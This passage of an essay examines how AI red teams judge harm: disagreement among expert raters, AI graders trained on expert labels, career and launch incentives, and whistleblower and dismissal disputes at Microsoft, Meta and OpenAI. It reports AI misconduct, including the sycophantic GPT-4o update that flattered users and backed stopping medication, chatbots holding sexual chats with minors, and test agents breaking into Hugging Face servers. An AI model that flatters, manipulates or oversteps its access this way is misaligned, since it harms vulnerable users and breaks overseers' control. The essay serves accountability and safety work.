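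The design of the scoring form can also cause reviewers to disagree. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) describes an experiment in which legal experts scored AI answers either as a whole or point by point. Scoring separate points improved their agreement on correctness by 11%. A red team could likewise ask its reviewers whether the assistant spotted the danger, whether its advice increased the danger, and whether it offered help, before asking for an overall verdict.

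Raters should also judge some replies again a few weeks later, without seeing their first answers. Raters who contradict their earlier verdicts are probably guessing or tired. Jafari and colleagues couldn't check this because each psychiatrist rated each reply only once.

Then the raters should explain their reasons. A tester who didn't know that "gifts" can mean dowry will usually change the verdict after learning it, which shows that the original verdict was an error. The psychiatrists who disagreed about reminding users that they were talking to an AI had seen the same replies and understood the question. More facts about the replies would probably not have changed either one's mind. Consistent judgements like theirs suggest a principled standard but don't prove it, since someone can also apply a mistaken belief consistently.

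The experts will sometimes be the ones who are wrong. Some of the 10 replies that only the red team flagged may take product knowledge to recognise as harmful. For example, a caseworker might not realise that a reply quotes another user's saved conversation.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer discussion would resolve disagreements like the psychiatrists'. They think it could produce conformity instead of independent judgement, and that it assumes a correct answer exists. One of their psychiatrists said, "There's no blood test for a good response." In practice the objection applies mainly to disagreements about values. Discussion is still a good way to correct a tester who has misread a Tamil idiom, provided the team keeps the original ratings and adds any changes beside them.

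Their advice on recording dissent is useful. They recommend that experts state their general approach before they start, that evaluators measure reliability separately for each quality, and that cases of strong disagreement be treated more cautiously. For each disputed reply, a red team should record each rater's verdict, relevant experience and reasons, and what would change that rater's mind.

In the earlier example, the assistant told a woman in Chennai to invite her boyfriend to a relaxed family dinner. Two experts might have rated that reply harmless and a third rated it severe, because brothers who search a phone may become violent. The record should include that reason, along with the fact that only the third expert had supported couples under threat. It should also note that the third expert would have passed the reply if the assistant had first asked about violence. A majority vote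 would have cleared the reply and discarded the third expert's reasoning, which was the most useful result of the exercise.

### AI graders built from expert judgement

Experts can't read every reply from every new version of a product, so some companies train or instruct a language model to grade replies as experts would. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* how their company, Forum AI, does this. The company interviews senior experts about real AI outputs, turns their reasoning into written standards, and has other experts label examples using those standards. It then adjusts an AI grader until the grader's labels match theirs.

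They tested the method on AI answers about the news. Two experts labelled the answers, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.83 on the types of source cited and 0.72 on whether the answers were politically neutral. The grader's F1 scores against the experts' final labels were 0.81 and 0.86. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a grader misses something or raises a false alarm. In a separate comparison, the grader's agreement with the experts on spotting bad sources (kappa) was 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for two AI coding agents that wrote their own standards.

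That gap overstates what the interviews achieved. The two agents received a minimal description of the task and some example answers with their citations, but none of the experts' labels. The researchers then measured the agents against the experts' definition of a bad source. A fairer comparison would have been with a model that had read the finished standards. The expert-guided grader was also much weaker on whole answers, where its ranking of overall source quality had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' ranking. Forum AI builds these graders, so it has an interest in the result.

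Other graders also match experts about as well as experts match each other. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, an AI judge using the clinicians' form had an alpha of 0.81 with their consensus, compared with 0.77 for the clinicians. The higher figure doesn't mean the judge did better than the clinicians, for the reason given above about averages. An AI grader for HealthBench agreed with physicians roughly as often as physicians agreed with one another, which was 55% to 75% of the time.

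Graders can still score consistently too high or too low. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared AI judges with people who had rated replies in 1,000 conversations, and found that the AI judges broadly followed the human ratings but gave higher scores. A company that used such a judge to decide which replies were safe would approve too many unless it corrected for the inflated scores.

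The loss of dissent is harder to correct. Forum AI recognises that good experts can differ deeply, which it calls "reasonable pluralism", but it refers these cases to a larger group and, if necessary, settles them by majority vote. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a single label discards ambiguity that may matter, and plan to preserve it in future. In the suicide-risk study, about a quarter of the consensus ratings came from two-to-one splits, and a grader trained to match such ratings is not trained on the third clinician's objection.

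A grader also has its experts' blind spots on every reply it grades. If nobody on the panel knew about dowry, the grader could agree with the panel every time and still pass a dowry demand. Running two graders built from the same standards wouldn't reveal the gap, because they would probably miss the same things.

Graders are therefore best for repeated checks on questions where experts already agree, such as whether a new version still gives a crisis number. People should judge the disputed replies and a regular random sample of those the grader passed. Some of these people should be experts who did not help write the grader's standards, and they should see each reply without its grade.

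## How incentives shape what a team knows and looks for

A blind comparison can show that a red team keeps missing dowry demands, but not why nobody on the team has learned about dowry. One likely reason is that doing so wouldn't have helped anyone's career. A company promotes people for the kinds of work it measures. Over a few years, this affects whom it hires, what its staff choose to learn, which harms they look for, and which findings managers take seriously.

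### How a good finding can count for nothing

Suppose the company behind the marriage assistant judges its red team by the number of faults that engineers have fixed. One tester gets the assistant to repeat 30 caste slurs, and an engineer blocks them all with a filter in an afternoon. Another tester spends six weeks talking to caseworkers in Chennai and finds that the assistant often advises women in danger to confide in relatives. Fixing this means redesigning how the assistant asks about violence. That work is unfinished at the end of the quarter, so the company credits the first tester with 30 fixed faults and the second with none.

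This can change the team even if everyone acts in good faith. The second tester will probably look for faults that are quicker to find next time, or leave, and the manager will want the next hire to resemble the first tester. After two years, the team may have nobody who would notice the dangerous advice that the company disregarded when it was first reported.

Launch dates also affect which findings are welcome. A week before release, everyone is glad to hear about a fault that takes an hour to fix, but one that takes two months threatens other people's bonuses. Some harm findings conflict with engagement measures, such as time spent using a product. If the assistant tells a lonely user to phone a friend, the conversation ends and time spent falls.

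Someone assessing a red team would probably learn more by asking what its last few promoted members did to earn their promotions than by reading the team's mission statement.

### Earlier research on ethics work in AI companies

Researchers described these pressures among "responsible AI" staff, who work on the fairness and ethics of a company's systems, before they studied red teams in the same way. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that these staff struggle to prioritise ethics when a launch is due and to quantify it at companies that run on metrics. It also found that reorganisations break up the working relationships staff depend on and cause knowledge of earlier decisions to be lost. Ren and colleagues summarise this work as showing that raising an ethical concern becomes a personal risk, especially for employees from marginalised backgrounds.

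Widder and colleagues found that companies treat ethics duties as low-status "chores" and often give them to women or other underrepresented employees. They also found that time pressure narrows ethical discussion to problems that people think they can fix. Measuring a team by how many faults get fixed, as in the example above, would give it a formal incentive to focus on those problems.

Low status also limits a red team's expertise, because ambitious employees avoid work that doesn't lead to promotion. Those who do the work have little authority when they find a serious problem.

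### Seventeen interviews in China

Ren and colleagues looked for such pressures in red teaming itself. They interviewed 17 people in China, two of them as a pilot. Of the other 15, six worked at technology companies, either as red-teamers or as engineers and managers responsible for AI risks. Five were university researchers, two worked for outside testing firms, and two worked on government projects. The average age was 26, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year.

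The sample is small and young, and was recruited through social networks and the interviewees' own contacts. It can show how incentives affect a red team, but not how often. Some of the strongest stories come from people who weren't employees of the company they tested. Ren and colleagues group what they heard under organisational resistance, inertia and "mediocracy".

Resistance means a company refuses or delays a change that would address a red team's finding. Eleven participants described red teaming that began after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, a fault in the basic design is very expensive to fix.

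One outsourced tester's team made a weather prediction system produce fake disaster warnings with entertaining touches, which the leadership thought might work as social media promotion. The testers also got into the backend and paused the sensors that supplied the AI. The defenders had no means of fixing this flaw, which implied that the system had to be rebuilt. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said, meaning the defenders.

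Another outsourced tester recalled a boss hinting on the fifth day of testing that the blue team should win, to avoid trouble later. Testing firms depend on their clients' goodwill, so these two accounts don't directly show what happens to in-house testers. The closest account from inside a company is milder. An engineer who tested a virtual try-on app for clothes and makeup said that early results fell short of the standard for release on Apple's App Store, which brought a lot of pressure. Her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

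Inertia means that a team finds little because its routines discourage it from looking hard. A university researcher said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults in that training and become less creative. This is plausible, but the researcher was describing in-house teams from the outside. An expert on a government project said from first-hand experience that the manager told testers to use their imaginations and skip any attack already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. That instruction encourages testers to find new attacks but leaves the old fixes untested.

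Hiring experts didn't always solve the problem. A company building a therapy chatbot brought in psychologists who knew the standard clinical questionnaires well. But users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them the same questions, and the company had to shorten the questions. The psychologists needed to learn how people behave with a chatbot, and someone has to pay for the time that takes.

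Ren and colleagues use the term "mediocracy" for removing only the worst harms, often just enough to keep regulators away. An engineer at an e-commerce company said that violations were common in the industry and that regulators were unlikely to single the company out. The company would avoid being the least compliant, but "we'll aim to be the second least". At a social media platform, a team of four checked a bot that writes comments under users' posts. Each member had a share of a fixed keyword list, and their discussions stayed within it, so no one was responsible for harms that had no keyword.

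One employee gave a less bleak account. When people testing the therapy chatbot showed signs of distress, the company offered to talk to them in person and arranged for a counsellor to follow up. The employee called this a duty.

The interviews also support the earlier findings about status. One red team consisted entirely of part-time interns. On another project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team. At one company, managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered more "stable" and less likely to quit. The managers apparently chose testers for their endurance rather than for what they might recognise in the images.

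The study confirms two of the older findings, about launch pressure and low status. It also suggests that resistance grows with the cost of the fix, so the most serious design faults may be the hardest to report. It provides less evidence on metrics and reorganisations, and the better evidence on those comes from OpenAI and Meta.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists replies that users reported, including praise for an absurd business idea and support for someone's decision to stop taking medication.

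OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. Automated evaluations scored it on maths, coding, conversation and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might cause. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares versions by users' ratings, preferences and usage. Experienced model designers also talked to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks".

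The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on those remarks alone, and chose to launch it. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

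The testers' concern was at a disadvantage because nobody had put it in a form the release process could use. The description "slightly off" doesn't specify who might get hurt or how badly. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy for some time but had no pre-release evaluation for it, so there was no test result that could count against the model. Its research on emotional reliance wasn't part of the release process either. The company also doesn't mention any rule for how much unease among testers should stop a launch.

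The good A/B test results were also weak evidence against the testers' worry. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test then used the same kind of rating to judge the result. A model that had learned to please users would be expected to do well on that test, so the good score might even have been a symptom of sycophancy.

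This case involves both failures. The company overruled testers who had noticed something, but the testers hadn't fully recognised the harm. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. The testers were model designers, and a psychologist might have seen sooner what constant agreement could do to someone who was becoming delusional. It is unclear how much the launch schedule mattered. OpenAI doesn't blame a deadline in its account, but Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report from that month that the company had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing.

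OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or personality, block a release even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. That promise addresses the real weakness. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In July 2025, however, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

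Even when a safety team has measured a harm, the product team may not listen. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that OpenAI's safety staff and a team at MIT analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. The safety researchers considered nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but weren't sure how hard to push the product team.

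According to three employees, some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed until reports emerged months later of severe effects on some users. A break reminder takes little work to add and is easy to remove, so it hardly needed strong proof, although the critics had a point because lonely people may simply use chatbots more. The GPT-4o update went to everyone based on a test with a small number of users, and a company will keep making this kind of mistake if it demands more evidence for a warning than for a launch.

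### Chatbots for minors at Meta

Court filings from New Mexico describe a more direct conflict. The state's attorney general alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected the recommendations of its integrity staff, who work on abuse and harmful content, and declined to set reasonable limits on sexual conversations between chatbots and children. The main evidence is the messages from safety staff and the dispute over parental controls, both described earlier. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, also describes a March 2024 message about "Romance AI chatbots" that would be open to users under 18.

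One document supports Meta's reply that Zuckerberg had asked for limits. In February 2024, an employee relayed Zuckerberg's view that companions should not have explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers. The filings suggest that Zuckerberg accepted some restrictions and refused others.

If the allegation is right, the decision probably affected more than one product. Staff who "pushed hard" for parental controls and lost would have learned that such recommendations may not be worth the effort. The filings don't show whether they stopped making them, and if they did, there would be few documents recording it.

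### Automated risk reviews

Meta has also changed who looks for harm. Until 2025, human assessors had to approve new features before they reached billions of users. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) described internal documents with a plan to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks and what to do about them. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements. Human review would remain possible, for example for projects with new risks, but would no longer be the default.

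Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. Meta's Irish headquarters would continue to oversee products and data in the European Union.

This plan gives a larger role in spotting harm to Meta's product teams, which the company judges partly on how quickly they launch products. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't primarily evaluate them on privacy. He said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

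The latest public account of how far this has gone is *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026), by Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product. Protti writes that the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and that in most cases AI does a first pass while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases. The goal is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". Protti gives no percentage, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta has reached 90%. They also can't tell how closely an expert looks at a typical case.

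The system could help with one problem from the Chinese interviews, because it scans proposals and code while engineers are still writing them, when faults are easy to fix and nobody has much to lose by admitting them. It also checks products against a library of policies and regulations, which should work well for a missing consent notice but probably badly for harms that nobody has written down. EPIC, a US privacy campaign group, argues that risk assessment requires several kinds of expertise and an understanding of who will use a product and whom it will affect. If the marriage assistant's product team has never heard of untouchability, it won't mention caste in the questionnaire, and the AI system may not check for it.

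Content moderation is a separate process from red teaming, but Meta's experience with it gives some support to this worry. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises a Guardian report in which employees said that the company's AI moderation struggles with nuance, particularly outside English. Meta replied that in tests its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against violating content and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because average performance can improve while performance in a particular language, such as Tamil, gets worse.

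One employee in the same report repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem before discovering that Meta had disbanded them. Ali and colleagues described this harm from reorganisation. Testers can make little use of knowledge about past abuse if they can't find the people who have it.

The volume of work is also rising. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a summary of a Reuters investigation, reports that changes to Meta's internal code rose by 220% in a year as the company adopted AI agents, while new or updated features that reached users rose by only 36%. Major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose by 40%. These figures don't cover social harms, but they illustrate the trouble with rewarding activity, since someone has to check all those changes and most of them apparently don't benefit users.

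### When finding harm pays

Missing a harm can also cost a company enough money to pay for a great deal of red teaming. According to Fortune (2026), the $375 million New Mexico verdict against Meta in March 2026 was the maximum allowed for 75,000 violations of a state consumer protection law, which works out at $5,000 each. PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) reports a far larger penalty in October 2026, in a case about Facebook privacy.

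A company has more incentive to look for a harm when someone is likely to trace it to the product. Let *H* be the damage a fault does to users, *t* the chance that someone traces it to the product, and *s* the share of the damage that the company bears through fines, compensation and lost customers if the fault is traced. On average, shipping the fault costs the company *t* × *s* × *H*. Suppose the damage is $20 million, the company would bear half of it, and a delay to fix the fault costs $1 million. If the chance of tracing is 80%, shipping costs $8 million on average, so delaying is cheaper. If the chance is 5%, shipping costs $500,000 on average, so the company saves money by shipping even though users still suffer $20 million in damage.

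The incentive therefore works best for harms that are shocking, clearly illegal and easy to trace, such as sexual conversations with children, leaked personal data or a false accusation against a named person. In August 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to prevent children in the state from having romantic or sexualised exchanges with its chatbots, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. Meta said it would appeal. A red team that finds the same fault at another company now has a strong argument for fixing it.

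Bad publicity can change a company's behaviour faster than a court can. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, partly because anyone could see the problem from a few screenshots. Nick Clegg had warned colleagues at Meta of an "inevitable societal backlash" over sexualised companions, and the company removed teenagers' access to its AI companions in January 2026, after the backlash. Pressure on Meta's reputation eventually protected those users, but Clegg's warning alone apparently hadn't been enough.

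These pressures are much weaker for harms that no single user can see. A Dalit man whom the marriage assistant ranks slightly lower doesn't know which matches he never received. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, are hard to trace to one product. And people who speak a language that few journalists or lawyers speak have less chance of holding a company accountable.

Harms that a whole industry causes can also go unaddressed. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the judge did not restrict autoplay and infinite scroll, reasoning that rivals use them too and that restricting only Meta's would harm the company. The Chinese e-commerce engineer was relying on much the same protection. A red team that reports such a harm is asking its employer to accept a disadvantage that competitors avoid.

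Liability can discourage a company from looking for harms. The jury in the first New Mexico trial saw internal documents containing employees' calculations, and the case centered on the gap between what Meta knew and what it told the public. A company can close that gap by fixing faults or being more open, but it can also make sure that nobody writes the faults down, which is cheaper in the short run.

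Business customers tend to reward the search for harms that would affect them. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website has good reason to ask for evidence that the chatbot won't invent loan terms. But a matchmaking company that licenses the marriage assistant might find that the families who pay for its service prefer matches within their caste. The company would then have little reason to complain that the assistant ranks Dalits lower, and it might object if the red team got the rankings fixed.

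## How employment creates conflicts of interest for experts

Suppose the matchmaking company objects to fixing the caste rankings. The tester who reported them must decide how hard to argue with an employer who pays their salary, reviews their work and perhaps sponsors their visa. The tester has a conflict of interest whatever they decide, but calling them biased requires evidence that the conflict changed a verdict.

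### What each tie can influence

A salary probably influences testers most when they decide whether to escalate a finding over a manager's head. Recording an unfavourable finding is seldom risky, since the company pays testers to do that, but insisting on it after a manager has rejected it can put their jobs at risk. A red team that fears for its budget also has a reason to exaggerate what it finds, so the pressure doesn't always favour the product.

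Owning shares in the company gives a tester a reason to rate harms as less severe. A tester might own $800,000 in shares, including $500,000 in unvested shares that they would lose on leaving the company. If a "severe" rating delays a launch and takes 1% off the company's value, the tester loses $8,000. But if arguing for that rating raises the chance of dismissal by three percentage points, the expected loss from unvested shares is $15,000. Banning testers from trading shares would not alone remove either incentive.

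Hopes of promotion can affect how testers word their findings, as well as which tests they choose. A tester whose promotion depends on the product's manager may write that "some users may receive unsuitable guidance" when the assistant has given advice that could get a woman killed.

Escalating concerns or warning the public is riskier for employees on work visas. In the United States, someone on an H-1B visa, the main one for skilled workers, usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. Indian nationals receive most of these visas. On a team in California, the person who knows most about family life in Tamil Nadu may therefore also face the greatest risk in a dispute with the employer.

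Confidentiality agreements mainly restrict public warnings. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees who red-team may be unable to raise concerns publicly without breaching such an agreement or the company's norms. These agreements can also prevent a tester from showing a worrying AI reply to a caseworker who could explain it.

In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back vested shares, and OpenAI dropped the terms. In July, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that they had filed a complaint about OpenAI's severance and non-disclosure agreements, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's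 not silencing staff* (2024). US Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed an open letter in June 2024 asking for better protection for whistleblowers. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. This suggests that they considered punishment a real risk, though it doesn't prove that the company would have punished them.

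Loyalty to colleagues can bias a tester without any threat, which makes it harder to notice. A tester who eats lunch with the marriage assistant's engineers knows how hard they worked and may choose the lower rating when a problem's severity is borderline. The tester may also soften the wording of a report or settle a problem privately, leaving no record of it for the people who decide on release.

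The prospect of future jobs can discourage evaluators from giving public warnings, even after they leave an employer. Few organisations hire AI evaluators, so someone who wants another job in the field has a reason to avoid becoming known as difficult. People do move between these organisations. Before joining OpenAI, Tomek Korbak worked at its rival Anthropic, and Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for other companies. Jasmine Wang was an intern at OpenAI, led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and then returned to OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these moves influenced their judgement.

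### Whom the company's lawyer represents

An in-house lawyer's conflict comes partly from the rules of the profession. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states have adopted with changes, a lawyer who works for an organisation represents the organisation, not the manager who asks for advice, the tester who found the fault, or the people the product harms. If a lawyer on the red team learns that the marriage assistant tells women in danger to confide in their relatives, the lawyer's duty is to advise the company on its own position.

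That advice may still protect the women, because the risk of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to fix the fault. The model rules also normally require the lawyer to take a matter higher, to the board if necessary, if someone in the company is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company substantial injury. This duty depends on injury to the company, so it may not apply to lawful advice that endangers users.

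A separate rule permits but doesn't require a lawyer to reveal confidential information to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, permits this only when the harm would result from a criminal act.

A tester who tells the company's lawyer about pressure from a manager may think the conversation is private, but the lawyer represents the company, which can decide to give the tester's account to a regulator or use it in a dispute with the tester. Lawyers are supposed to explain whom they represent when the interests of the company and an employee diverge. A tester who wants advice about their own position needs a separate lawyer.

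### Frank testing and secret results

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that this privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell a company's lawyers. One reason was that lawyers can't give sound advice if staff are afraid to tell them the facts.

The same reasoning applies to red teaming. A tester might write "this advice could get her killed" in a privileged memo to the company's lawyer, but hesitate to put it in an engineering ticket that a victim's family could obtain in a lawsuit. Privilege may therefore help the company learn about the danger sooner and in plainer words.

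But legal privilege can also keep the memo from the family, the public and outside evaluators. It belongs to the company, so the tester can't waive it. Lawyers may also restrict who sees the memo inside the company, because wide circulation can weaken the claim that it is confidential. The engineer who has to fix the assistant might then receive only a vague summary.

Attorney-client privilege protects a communication but not the facts in it, so a court can still ask the tester what the assistant replied. Sending a report through a lawyer doesn't automatically protect it. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had directed the work. The bank had claimed a related protection for documents prepared for litigation, but the court rejected the claim because the bank would have needed a very similar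 report anyway for business reasons.

Lawyers can also influence what researchers write. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't protect some communications between Meta and its lawyers about research on harm to teenagers. The judge found that the lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings to reduce the company's liability, and applied an exception for advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta said the discussions were routine and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings.

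A company can keep much of the benefit by running harm tests as ordinary engineering work, with ordinary records, and asking lawyers separately what the results mean legally. The records will be somewhat less frank, because they may come out in court. This still seems better than sending everything through the legal department, because the people who decide on release need to see what the testers found.

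### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's AI image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time, though he didn't work on the product. CNBC reported in March 2024 that the tool had produced sexualised images of women in violent scenes, teenagers with assault rifles, and demons in response to a prompt about abortion rights.

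By Jones's account, he started reporting problems internally in December 2023. Microsoft acknowledged his concerns but would not withdraw the product. It referred him to OpenAI, whose model the product used. When OpenAI didn't answer, he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking its board to suspend the model. He said Microsoft's legal department told him, through his manager, to delete the letter immediately, and that it never gave him the explanation he asked for. He complied, but later wrote to US senators, the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board.

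Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and encouraged them to use its internal reporting channels so it could properly investigate and test their findings. Microsoft and OpenAI both said they had investigated the technique Jones first reported and that it did not bypass their safety systems.

That reply addresses a security flaw, but many of the images Jones later described needed no special technique. Filters can work as designed and still let a short, ordinary prompt produce a disturbing image, so Jones and the companies could both have been right about what they tested. Microsoft blocked some of the prompts after CNBC asked about the images, which suggests that it saw some merit in his complaint.

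The request to delete the letter shows how a lawyer's duty to protect a company's interests can affect a public warning. A company can have legitimate reasons to keep a possible flaw private until it is fixed, such as to avoid helping attackers. Without Microsoft's explanation, nobody outside the company can tell whether its reason was a good one.

### Ryan Beiermeister and the planned "adult mode"

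Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president for product policy, and her team wrote rules and safeguards for the use of the company's products. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026. The Wall Street Journal's sources said she had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual conversations with ChatGPT. She reportedly also doubted that the company could reliably block child exploitation content and keep adult material away from teenagers. Some other staff and outside advisers also objected, according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026).

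OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing Beiermeister was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI praised her work and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised there.

In *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, Landymore invites readers to draw a conclusion from the political climate and from a mentoring programme for women that the executive had started. Neither is evidence about what the executive did or why OpenAI dismissed her.

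The order of events is also weak evidence, because objecting to risky plans is part of a policy chief's job. Suppose that, before hearing about any objection, someone puts the chance that a dismissal was retaliation at 20%. Everyone dismissed in retaliation for an objection must have made one. If 80% of policy staff object to some plan each year, then about 80% of those dismissed for other reasons will have objected too. Learning that a dismissed employee had objected then raises the chance of retaliation only to about 24%:

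0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.24

If only 10% of staff ever objected, the result would be about 71%. These figures are invented, but they show that timing means much less for people whose job is to object.

Better evidence would include when the complaint against Beiermeister arrived, who investigated it, and how OpenAI treated similar complaints against people who hadn't opposed the plan. Even a finding on the complaint wouldn't establish why OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister, because a company can enforce a genuine rule only against its critics or dismiss someone wrongly after an honest mistake. None of this evidence is public, so the reason for the dismissal remains disputed.

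### The three safety researchers at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni on 1 October 2026. All three worked on AI safety, including how to monitor models and test whether they behave as people intend. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI then let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the incident for six days. Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

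Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, traces OpenAI's inquiry into the three researchers to a September article about the design of a new OpenAI model. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, a messaging app. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026), the team reportedly found that the chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages.

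OpenAI says the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company denies that it dismisses anyone for raising concerns. It praised the researchers' "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas" (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026).

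The researchers deny leaking confidential information. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say they were not the source of the September article, which they say undermined their own work. Their accounts of what happened to each of them differ:

- Korbak says he heard, only verbally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quotes his reply: "Talking to METR was my job."
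- Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- Wang says the reason she received was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and says she reported the mistake within minutes.

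Neither account is complete. OpenAI hasn't published the material it says the researchers mishandled, though it may have privacy or security reasons. The researchers are defending their reputations. Disappearing messages are a common privacy setting and don't prove a leak, but they may have erased evidence that could have cleared someone. Constantin reports that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. The answers would be better evidence of what happened than the timing is. Whether the law protects such disclosures is a separate question.

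The researchers warn that their dismissal is "chilling" OpenAI's open culture. No survey of the remaining staff has tested this, and the researchers have a stake in the dispute. Their warning is still plausible, because even a fair dismissal can make staff cautious. Staff who don't know exactly which rule their colleagues broke may avoid conversations that the company would have allowed.

OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with outside researchers, and that such discussions were normal at the company. A written rule on what staff may show outsiders, and who can approve it, would make such disputes less likely. It would also help red teams recognise harms, because testers who are afraid to consult outsiders, such as a caseworker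 in Chennai, may never learn why a model's reply is dangerous.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or limit evaluators' access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. So the work with METR continues. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. No public evidence shows that the dismissals caused the restrictions.

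### When a conflict becomes a bias

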